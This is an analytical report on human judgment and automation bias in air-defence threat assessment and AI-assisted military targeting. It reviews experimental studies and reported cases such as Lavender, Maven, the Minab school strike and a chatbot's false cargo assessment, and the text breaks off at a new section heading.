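*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises interviews and experiments on how experienced people judge an aircraft for themselves. The participants were US Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs. The researchers identified 18 cues that such people use, but the participants typically looked at only 6 to 13 of them. The most important was where the aircraft came from, followed by its reply to the electronic "friend or foe" query, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civil air route and its radar signature.

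Participants began with a guess about the type of aircraft, such as an airliner, which gave them a starting threat rating and a set of expectations. They then checked cues in a fairly fixed order. An aircraft that behaved as expected got a low rating, and unexpected cues changed the rating by different amounts. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the rating, while 500 knots added 1.8.

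This partly supports Olsson. The researchers found no evidence that participants dropped their first guess when the data conflicted with it. Participants instead fitted the conflicting data into the guess, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation. Someone who has decided that an aircraft is an airliner might, for instance, attribute its low altitude to engine trouble. But one surprising value among the six main cues was often enough to change the threat rating, even though the guess about the aircraft's type stayed the same. Under Bayes' rule, the same surprise would also have made the other types more probable.

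The researchers turned these findings into a program and compared its threat ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.71, so the program's ratings accounted for about half of the variation in the human ones. Like the participants, the program rated enemy aircraft higher than friendly ones. However, a program that imitates experts will also reproduce their mistakes. Neither set of ratings can be checked for calibration, because the ratings are not probabilities.

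### Alarms graded by likelihood

The simplest output is an alarm that is either on or off. Designers usually set a low threshold to avoid missing real dangers. This produces many false alarms, which lead people to respond slowly or stop responding, an effect known as "cry wolf". In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a likelihood alarm, which has several levels to show how likely the danger is to be real.

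*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with three-stage and four-stage versions. The 44 participants, all master's students, calculated orders for chemicals in a simulated chemical plant while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, the participant had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. All three systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones, and each gave 68 alerts. They differed only in how they divided those alerts.

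| Display | Alert | Times shown | Share that were real | Times participants acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made the most wrong decisions with the ordinary alarm, fewer with three stages and the fewest with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Neither the number of faulty containers they missed nor their performance on the ordering task differed significantly between the systems.

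These figures also allow a rough test of how well people used the probabilities. A wrong decision in either direction lost two points, so the best policy was to act only when an alert was more than 50% likely to be real. With the ordinary alarm, only 43% of alerts were real, so participants should have ignored all of them, which would have led to about 29 mistakes. Instead they acted on 38 alerts with no way to tell real ones from false ones, which on average gives about 35 mistakes. The same calculation gives about 22 mistakes with three stages and about 18 with four, against 17 for the best policy in both cases.

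The participants had practised with the system, and the researchers had told them the true percentages before the main test. They knew that 43% of the alarms were real, yet they acted on a little over half of all alarms instead of applying a threshold. This fits a tendency Wiczorek and colleagues describe, in which people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are correct. It also gives some support to Olsson's point about middling probabilities. But similar participants came close to the best possible result when the display separated strong alerts from weak ones.

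The extra stages may not have caused the improvement. People using the four-stage display acted on most red and amber alerts and ignored nearly all the yellow ones, so they may have treated the four levels as two. An ordinary alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases would have gone off 34 times and been right about 68% of the time. Acting on every alarm would also have led to about 17 mistakes. The researchers raise this possibility and cite an earlier experiment in which a stricter setting made people respond more reliably to an ordinary alarm without changing the total number of misses.

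Earlier tests had similar results. Wiczorek and Manzey used the same simulated plant to compare an ordinary alarm with a three-stage one. Participants responded to about 70% of the ordinary alarms, compared with 99% of the three-stage system's red alarms and 31% of its yellow warnings. In the other studies that Wiczorek and colleagues review, graded alarms generally led people to respond more often to real alerts and less often to false ones, particularly when they were busy and the system gave many false alarms.

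The plant experiment penalized misses and false actions equally, but on a warship, missing an incoming missile may do far more harm than wasting a decoy. If a miss were four times as harmful as a false action, the threshold for acting would be 20%, and every yellow warning, with its 29% chance of being real, would justify action. Participants ignored about three-quarters of those warnings. They might have behaved differently under other penalties, but the experiment didn't test this, and people may take a yellow light to mean that there is no hurry.

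### Numbers, words and evidence

The air-defence officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted disliked numerical threat ratings. They considered threat a vague idea and felt a number made it look more precise than it was. They preferred "high", "medium" and "low", and thought three levels were enough.

Some experiments support parts of this opinion. In the research that Liebhaber and Feher reviewed, showing probabilities as graphics led to less biased judgments and less risk-taking. Kirschenbaum and Arruda found in 1994 that graphic formats worked better for comparisons, such as judging which of two aircraft is more threatening. Other work found that people understand verbal descriptions more easily than numbers.

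A label such as "medium" may be enough for an officer deciding which aircraft to look at next, but it's less useful for deciding whether to fire. If the threshold for firing is 20% in one situation and 80% in another, the officer has to know roughly where in the middle range the aircraft lies. A display could meet both needs by showing the word first and the figure on request. The officers' objection would still be reasonable if the figure were only a threat value.

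A display can also show the reasons for an assessment. In the 1990s the US Navy developed a prototype decision support system with a panel listing the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft. The panel was meant to make a crew consider other explanations before engaging an aircraft that might be friendly or neutral. Experienced personnel thought the program behind the panel ranked threats too simply, which prompted the studies of human threat assessment.

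In interviews, officers asked for ways to compare hypotheses, the raw data behind an assessment, and base rates showing how common an event was. Granting those requests would address some of Olsson's concerns. A base rate makes it harder to forget that most aircraft are harmless, and a second hypothesis gives operators another possible explanation for conflicting data. But interviews can't show whether a full list of hypotheses would reduce mistakes under pressure. A list also takes time to read, and participants in the Navy studies rarely used all the information they already had.

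### Showing the situation or recommending an action

A correct recommendation saves the operator time compared with a description of the situation, but if the recommendation is wrong, the operator has to notice the error and then work out a different answer.

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury tested an imperfect decision aid in an aircraft identification and engagement task. Some people received information about an aircraft's status, and others received a recommendation. The aid's errors hurt performance more when they came as recommendations, because people who received only the status still had to decide for themselves.

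Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar difference in 2007, although it depended on how reliable the system was. Eighteen participants made targeting decisions in a command simulation, with and without an automated aid. One version of the aid organised the information, and three others also supported the decision, to different degrees. When the aid was right, people decided faster than they did without it. When an aid that was right 80% of the time made a mistake, accuracy fell further with the three decision aids than with the information aid. With an aid that was right only 60% of the time, mistakes reduced accuracy with both types, so limiting a system to information doesn't protect people when the system is unreliable.

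In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied a design problem for a planned US Navy version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, some of them circling until they were assigned a target. If an enemy missile launcher appeared, an operator would have to choose which Tomahawk to send.

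Selecting a missile can be divided into steps. Software can find the missiles that have enough fuel and the right warhead, a task that would overwhelm a person checking 128 missiles by hand. Which of those missiles is best may depend on facts that the software lacks. For example, an intelligence agency may expect another target to appear soon, or one missile may be losing its communications link. An operator who goes straight to the software's choice skips comparing the missiles, which is when such a fact would normally come up.

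Their experiment involved 64 engineering students, who trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz on reading the display. The students worked from a printed table of missile data. One version left them to work out the answer, and the other highlighted suggested solutions. The researchers compared how quickly and correctly they decided. Cummings and Guerlain conclude that more automation did not necessarily improve performance, and that the recommendation created a risk of automation bias. The designers therefore automated the retargeting decision as little as possible. However, a paper table differs greatly from a combat display, and students have little outside knowledge to correct a recommendation with.

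Akash and colleagues simulated a search for gunmen that shows why the action threshold behind a recommendation matters. Participants had to search buildings as quickly as possible. Searching a building took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but meeting a gunman in light armour added another 20 seconds. Wearing heavy armour unnecessarily therefore wasted 4 seconds, while wearing light armour when there was a gunman wasted 16. The threshold for wearing heavy armour is therefore a 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 20%, probability of a gunman.

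If the chance of a gunman is 40%, a display that gives only the more probable answer shows "no gunmen". A participant who acts on it will choose light armour, which takes an average of 11 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A recommendation based on the right threshold avoids this mistake without requiring the participant to calculate anything. A participant who sees the level of danger can also avoid it, but only if they realise that a 40% risk is high enough to justify heavy armour. People who are poor at choosing from probabilities may therefore do better with a good recommendation, although a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong danger level.

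### Following wrong advice and missing silent failures

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result: errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong guidance, such as a false alarm, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

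On a warship, an officer commits the first kind of error by firing at an airliner that the system has labelled hostile, although its altitude and course suggest otherwise, and the second by overlooking a missile on the radar because no alarm has sounded. The officer can catch a false alarm by checking the one object it identifies, but catching a threat the system has missed requires constantly watching everything, the work the system was supposed to take over.

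*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, uses narrower terms, connecting automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. The study examined how people react to each error when it is the first failure after a long period of correct operation. This is a realistic test for a navy, because crews may see a system work properly for months before it fails in an emergency.

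People also follow wrong advice for different reasons. They may not check the other instruments, or they may check them and dismiss the contradiction. They can also look directly at a contradictory reading without taking it in. A display that puts the evidence beside the advice would mainly help people who don't check the other instruments.

People also miss events without automation, so measuring an aid's effect requires a comparison with unaided work. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people who did a monitoring task with an automated aid to people who did the same task without it. The aid was right in about 88% of cases. When it failed to report an event, its users were more likely to miss the event than the unaided group was, so the aid caused some of the omissions. Overall, however, participants with the aid were right 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for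 those without it.

The aid thus improved people's performance on average but worsened it when the aid failed. The aided group's score was almost the same as the aid's reliability, which suggests that people added little to it. If they had recognised every failure of the aid and then performed as well as the unaided group, they would have been right in roughly 98% of cases (88% from the aid, plus 84% of the remaining 12%). Nobody could expect people to recognise every failure, but the gap between that figure and their actual score shows how much of the possible benefit of a human check was missing.

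Imperfect automation also affects professionals. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, tested air traffic controllers with a system that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable system than they did manually. Their performance fell significantly when the system was imperfect, and marginally more when it tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to give false alarms. Their ratings of trust did not differ between the conditions, so asking operators whether they trust a system may not reveal a problem.

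A more accurate system can make each failure harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid can still lead to far fewer wrong actions overall. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and people follow 80% of its errors, they act wrongly in 0.8% of cases, compared with 10% for a system that is wrong in 20% of cases and whose errors people follow half the time. But operators of the more accurate system are less prepared for its rare failures, which in air defence may involve a passenger aircraft.

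The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, when people reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. It can do just as much harm, since an officer who distrusts a correct "civilian" label may fire on civilians. A display that only made people more sceptical would reduce overreliance but increase aversion.

### Cadets and members of the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first identified a military target themselves. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Comparing the two answers shows whether a person gave up a correct judgment for bad advice or held on to a wrong one despite good advice.

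People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore increase over-reliance if it gives operators confidence in a system but teaches them little about how it fails.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Either result was plausible. Officers might rely on a machine because they have to decide quickly and know their own limits. But all West Point cadets learn about military technology and AI, and they can expect to depend on such systems in combat.

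The cadets were less prone than the public to distorted judgments, and their trust in the algorithm better matched the quality of its advice. This is encouraging for passing probabilities to a human operator, since most other experiments tested people without military training.

But the comparison does not prove that training made the difference. The army selects its cadets, and only 45% of those contacted completed the survey, in return for a very small course bonus. The public answered earlier, so familiarity with AI may have changed between the two surveys. Cadets are also not yet officers, and an online survey with a median length of 12 minutes can't reproduce fatigue, noise or the fear of being hit. Kahn and colleagues present the result as limited evidence that military education and exposure to AI can help.

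### What reduces the mistakes

In the research that Akash and colleagues reviewed, giving people more information about why a system recommended something generally increased their trust, but it often increased their workload too. Too much detail could slow people down and distract them from what mattered, and trust could fall if they could not understand or use the information. More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable, because a persuasive explanation may make the operator less likely to reject a wrong recommendation.

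Akash and colleagues therefore tried changing the amount of detail during the task. Their software estimated a participant's trust from whether they followed the robot's advice, and their workload from how long they took to respond. It also took into account whether the robot's last recommendation had been right. It then chose a low, medium or high level of detail for the next one. In their tests, adjusting the detail improved the joint performance of person and robot compared with a system that didn't adapt. A drawback for military use is that the software might show less of the evidence to an officer who wants to check an assessment.

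Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000, in *Automation bias and errors*, that teaching people about automation bias reduced the number who followed wrong instructions from the system, but not the number who missed events that the system had failed to report. This is plausible, since a trained person can question an alarm but has nothing to question when the system is silent.

The same experiment found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unreported events and to follow wrong directions. Requiring a second officer to approve an action may therefore achieve little if both officers rely on the same screen and software. The second officer would probably help more with a different source of information, such as a camera or a radio link to the aircraft.

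Practice with failures might also help by showing operators what a wrong assessment looks like. In the alarm experiment, participants did a practice round in which a sound followed every wrong decision, and afterwards they responded sensibly to the graded alerts. But all of them had this practice, so its separate effect is unknown. With the ordinary alarm, they still acted on too many alerts.

Operators could also record their own judgment before they see the system's output, then look again if the two differ. Participants in the experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Kahn and colleagues all did this, which made it possible to measure how the advice changed their minds. But no group saw the advice first, so the results cannot show whether the order reduced automation bias. An analyst with an hour to study a building has time to make a separate judgment first, but an officer with 50 seconds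 before a missile arrives may not have time both to do that and to use the system.

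## Human approval in AI-supported targeting

Human judgment ought to work better in planned strikes on buildings than in air defence, because an army usually has far more than 50 seconds to decide. A building does not move, staff may have listed it as a target years earlier, and several people review the proposal before anyone launches a weapon. But decision support systems now produce targets so quickly that the people who approve them can also run short of time.

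### From intelligence to a launch order

The US military calls a target that it selects in advance a deliberate target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and the Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, describe how such targets moved through the system before the American attack on Iran in February 2026. The steps are roughly these:

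1. Analysts study satellite images and other intelligence, and enter a site in a database with a classification such as "naval facility".
2. Software combines the entry with other data and scores or ranks the possible targets. It may also suggest a weapon.
3. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and "targeteers", who prepare targets for attack, review the proposal.
4. Military lawyers judge whether an attack would be lawful.
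5. A commander approves or rejects it.
6. A launch crew receives the order and fires.

According to Albergotti, reviewers also look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

This is an approval design, but the person at step 5 receives a recommendation that has already passed through four steps. The commander can reject a target on the list but will probably never hear of a better option that the software ranked too low to display. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, calls this the "triage trap".

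Some judgments in this chain have no probability attached. In British practice, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should. In the article's hypothetical case, an enemy commander is in a compound near an important cultural site. The identification is certain enough and the expected civilian harm is within the legal limits, but the commander is in secret talks about a ceasefire and is about to leave for an unknown destination. Raising the probability of a correct identification from 0.95 to 0.99 would not settle whether to kill him.

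### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system recommends 1,000 targets and gives each a 0.90 probability of being a valid military target. About 100 of them are not valid, and the reviewer cannot tell which ones from the probability, because it is the same for all 1,000.

The table shows how long one reviewer would need to check the whole list. The shares of errors caught are assumptions.

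| Time per target | Total time | Errors caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 100 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 10% | 90 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 50% | 50 |

On these assumptions, the longer review removes 40 more wrong targets and takes about 161 more hours, or about four hours of work for each wrong strike avoided. That is little work to spare a building full of people. Twenty-one reviewers could finish the whole review in one eight-hour shift, but three reviewers could not finish it before an attack planned for the next day.

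Even the ten-minute review leaves 50 wrong targets, and the reviewer may also reject some valid ones. If the reviewer rejects 10% of the 900 valid targets, 860 targets remain on the list and about 6% of them are wrong, compared with 10% before the review.

More informative probabilities would help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Suppose the system gives half of the 1,000 targets a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.81. The average is still 0.90 and about 100 targets are still wrong, but about 95 of those errors are in the 0.81 half. Reviewing only that half for ten minutes each takes 83 hours instead of 167 and covers nearly all the errors. Reviewers can divide their time this way only if they see each target's probability, rather than a list that marks all 1,000 as "recommended".

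A second reviewer who also catches half the errors would reduce the remaining 50 to 25, provided the two reviewers work from different evidence. If the mistake is in a file they both read, neither a second reviewer nor extra time helps much.

With a reliable weapon, acting at a probability of 0.90 makes sense only if a wrong strike is less than nine times as bad as leaving a real target alone. If a commander thinks that bombing a family's home is 20 times as bad as letting a fighter go for now, the action threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%, and all 1,000 recommendations fall below it. In air defence, the ship may be lost while the crew waits for better evidence, whereas a strike on a building may only be delayed by a day. Waiting is harder if the person targeted is about to leave.

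### Lavender in Gaza

Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The investigation, *‘Lavender’*, was published in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, and +972 also shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

The investigation described software that used surveillance data to rate almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Unless the ratings are calibrated, they are closer to threat values than to probabilities. Someone also has to choose the rating at which a person is added to the list. Lowering that threshold produces more targets and, if the ratings are at all accurate, a larger share of mistakes.

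Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the software's lists. According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), nobody had to check why the software had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence. One source told Abraham that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

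This check can catch a woman whom the software has wrongly marked, but not a male civilian who shares a name or a telephone with a fighter. If most of the mistakes are of the second kind, nearly all of them will get through, and extending the check to two minutes would probably not stop them.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites evidence from +972's reporting that the system made errors in up to 10% of cases. At that rate, up to 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked would be marked wrongly. The figure depends on what counts as an error, since someone has to decide whether a person with loose ties to an armed group belongs on the list. It covers only misidentified targets, so it leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in a strike on a correctly identified fighter.

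The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the conditions of international law and the army's own rules.

The two accounts conflict on what the software did, but less on the review than it may seem, because an army can require an independent examination and some of its officers can still spend 20 seconds on it. +972's evidence comes from anonymous soldiers with direct experience, who may have seen only part of the process. The military's reply states a rule but gives no figures on how often staff followed it. Logs of review times and rejections could settle much of the disagreement, but neither side has published any.

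### Maven in the war with Iran

The American system is better documented. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff plan a strike in a single program. It can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. According to Albergotti, it also takes in material from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scan and summarise documents.

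The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, cites 13,500 American strikes and states that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" can cover anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map, so we cannot tell from this figure how many targets the software chose. The totals also leave out how many recommendations people rejected, which would be the most useful number to have.

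War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure is the average time between strikes, not the length of each review. Staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand, and several people can work at once. Ten reviewers who shared 1,000 targets over two twelve-hour days would have more than 14 minutes for each.

Still, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets because talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, The New Indian Express' summary of Bloomberg's reporting and other sources. The pace later caused a different problem, as by July the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly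 exhausted. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with military success.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Accounts of the death toll differ:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
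- O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children.
- Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, gave at least 168 in March, citing UN and Iranian officials.
- Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, a campaigner's article from April, gives nearly 200 children and teachers.

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had still not released the findings on 26 November, when O'Connor wrote. Most of what follows therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

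The error began with an old record in an American database, which still classified the school's site as military. The land had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

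Officials told the Los Angeles Times that one American analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the main entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. It also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

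A record becomes less reliable with age, even if nobody makes a new mistake. Suppose that one in fifty sites on a target list changes its use each year, a rate invented for illustration. After seven years about 13% of the sites have changed, so an entry that was certainly right at first now has an 87% chance of being right. Software can lower the probability in this way only if it has the date of the last real check. For a building, "last reviewed in 2025" is little help if the reviewer only read the old entry and left it unchanged.

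The wrong classification then passed every human review. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. Five approvals based on the same database entry add almost no evidence, as when a network counts one report several times, but a commander who sees all five may reasonably feel more certain than after seeing one.

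One check that might have brought in other evidence did not take place, and another may not have. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered this for Minab. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such a review includes mapping the civilian surroundings, so it might have found the school, though the officials were not certain it would have.

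### What AI contributed at Minab

In the first weeks after the strike, many people blamed AI. Albergotti reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed those who had compiled the target list. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer comparison of satellite images or even an internet search would have shown the school.

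The officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry later attributed a larger role to AI than he had, but they did not contradict him about the old data. They told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

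If the staff did expect this, they made the error of omission typical of automation bias by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. According to Albergotti, the military had computer vision that could compare old and new satellite images, but commonly used it on such a target only after a human reviewer had noticed something odd. That practice made it more dangerous to rely on software to raise the alarm. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab.

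Maven stored the bad entry, and when staff fed the site into it with other candidates, the site came out among the recommended targets for the first day. The system thus probably affected how early the site came up for attack and how little time people had to examine it. But Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* states that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school, and none of the officials' accounts includes such a claim. The same bad entry on a paper list could have led to the same strike. It is less clear whether staff would have noticed the playground if a paper list had forced them to work more slowly.

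A UN fact-finding mission held the United States as a whole responsible. It reported in September that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. This finding doesn't depend on how much of the work the software did.

### Changes to Maven

After the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles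 Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

These changes directly address the failure at Minab. A business directory or a recent image provides evidence independent of the old database entry. An automatic check also covers every target, whether or not a reviewer is suspicious.

In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 100 errors, suppose an automatic check flags 80 of the errors and 45 of the valid targets. A person can examine these 125 recommendations for ten minutes each in about 21 hours, compared with 167 hours for the full list. If that person again catches half of the errors they examine, 60 remain, made up of 40 that were flagged and 20 that the check missed. This is nearly as good as a full human review, which would leave 50, and takes an eighth of the time. The result may be better in practice, since the flag shows what looks wrong.

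The 20 unflagged errors are the weak point. Before the strike, some staff made the unjustified assumption that Maven would warn them. Now that they have good reason to expect warnings, they will probably look less closely at targets that produce none. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many known errors the new check finds, so outsiders cannot tell whether 20 is too high or far too low.

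Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases. If Maven flags a school and a planner removes the school from one day's list, the wrong entry may stay in the database and reappear in the next plan.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported an error that arose earlier in the process, when an analyst was writing the intelligence. Its account is based on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

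Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays how, during the war with Iran, an analyst at a US special operations headquarters in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine information about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which the officials who received it treated like any other. The military prepared to intercept the ship, armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

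Shortly before the operation, officials read the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off. The ship continued its voyage. It is not publicly known why they looked again, what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that no information has emerged about which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

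The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because a report in the usual format looks as if an analyst has weighed the sources, even when nobody has. Readers would be more likely to question a rough note that said "the chatbot thinks these are nuclear parts." CNN's account, as relayed, mentions no probability that might have prompted readers to check the conclusion. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to explain the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

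People stopped this error, which counts in favour of human approval. A boarding operation takes time to assemble, and anyone in charge could easily cancel it until the boarding began. But the earlier readers of the report had all let the error through, and a single success is weak evidence of how often such checks work. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the US forces had no common guidelines for catching them.

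### Whether approval is real or nominal

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

Critics mostly accept that a person gives the order, but they doubt that the approval changes much. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have extremely little time to review the intelligence and make sure that a target is legitimate. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September similarly argued that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

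Both positions can be true of the same strike, because a commander may have full legal authority to reject a target but no practical way to discover that it is a school. The Pentagon's statement is about who has the authority. To find out whether the commander also had a real chance to catch a mistake, an investigator would need records that armed forces seldom publish, if they keep them at all.

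| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation as the reviewer saw it, with its probability and the date of each source | Whether the error was visible |
| How long the reviewer had the file open, and which sources they consulted | Whether they examined the evidence |
| Approvals, rejections and changes, with reasons | Whether people altered the list |
| Later checks of a random sample of approved and rejected targets | What share of the errors people caught |
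| Results of tests with deliberately false recommendations | How well reviewers do when the right answer is known |

No single record would be enough to show whether human approval is an effective check. Reviewers who reject two of 1,000 recommendations may be doing excellent work if only two were wrong, but their approval is close to worthless if 100 were. A short review may also be reasonable if a careful analyst spent a day on the same target the week before. The most useful figure is the share of wrong targets that reviewers rejected, and calculating it requires establishing afterwards what the targets really were.

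Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, considers this later check more important than whether a human or a machine decides. An army that doesn't assess the results cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. Lewis told O'Connor that, in his experience, harm to civilians often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can make the same errors faster if it copies the present process.

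This is hard to do from outside, as one attempt shows. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examines American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, introduced computer vision there. The figures come from the monitoring group Airwars and appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Airwars counted 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

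Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. Even that rise cannot be attributed to AI, because shortly before the software arrived President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which changed the conditions for attacks there. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that the software reduced harm.

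Researchers cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the new rules without knowing which strikes used AI, which the Pentagon rarely discloses and may not always know. Asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the department said, according to Hehir, that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the people who approved those strikes corrected a machine's recommendation, accepted one, or never received one.

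## How external units are controlled automatically

The main reason for letting an assessment control external units directly is a shortage of time. A ship under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond, while planners of an air strike can usually take another day to check a building.

### The time budget

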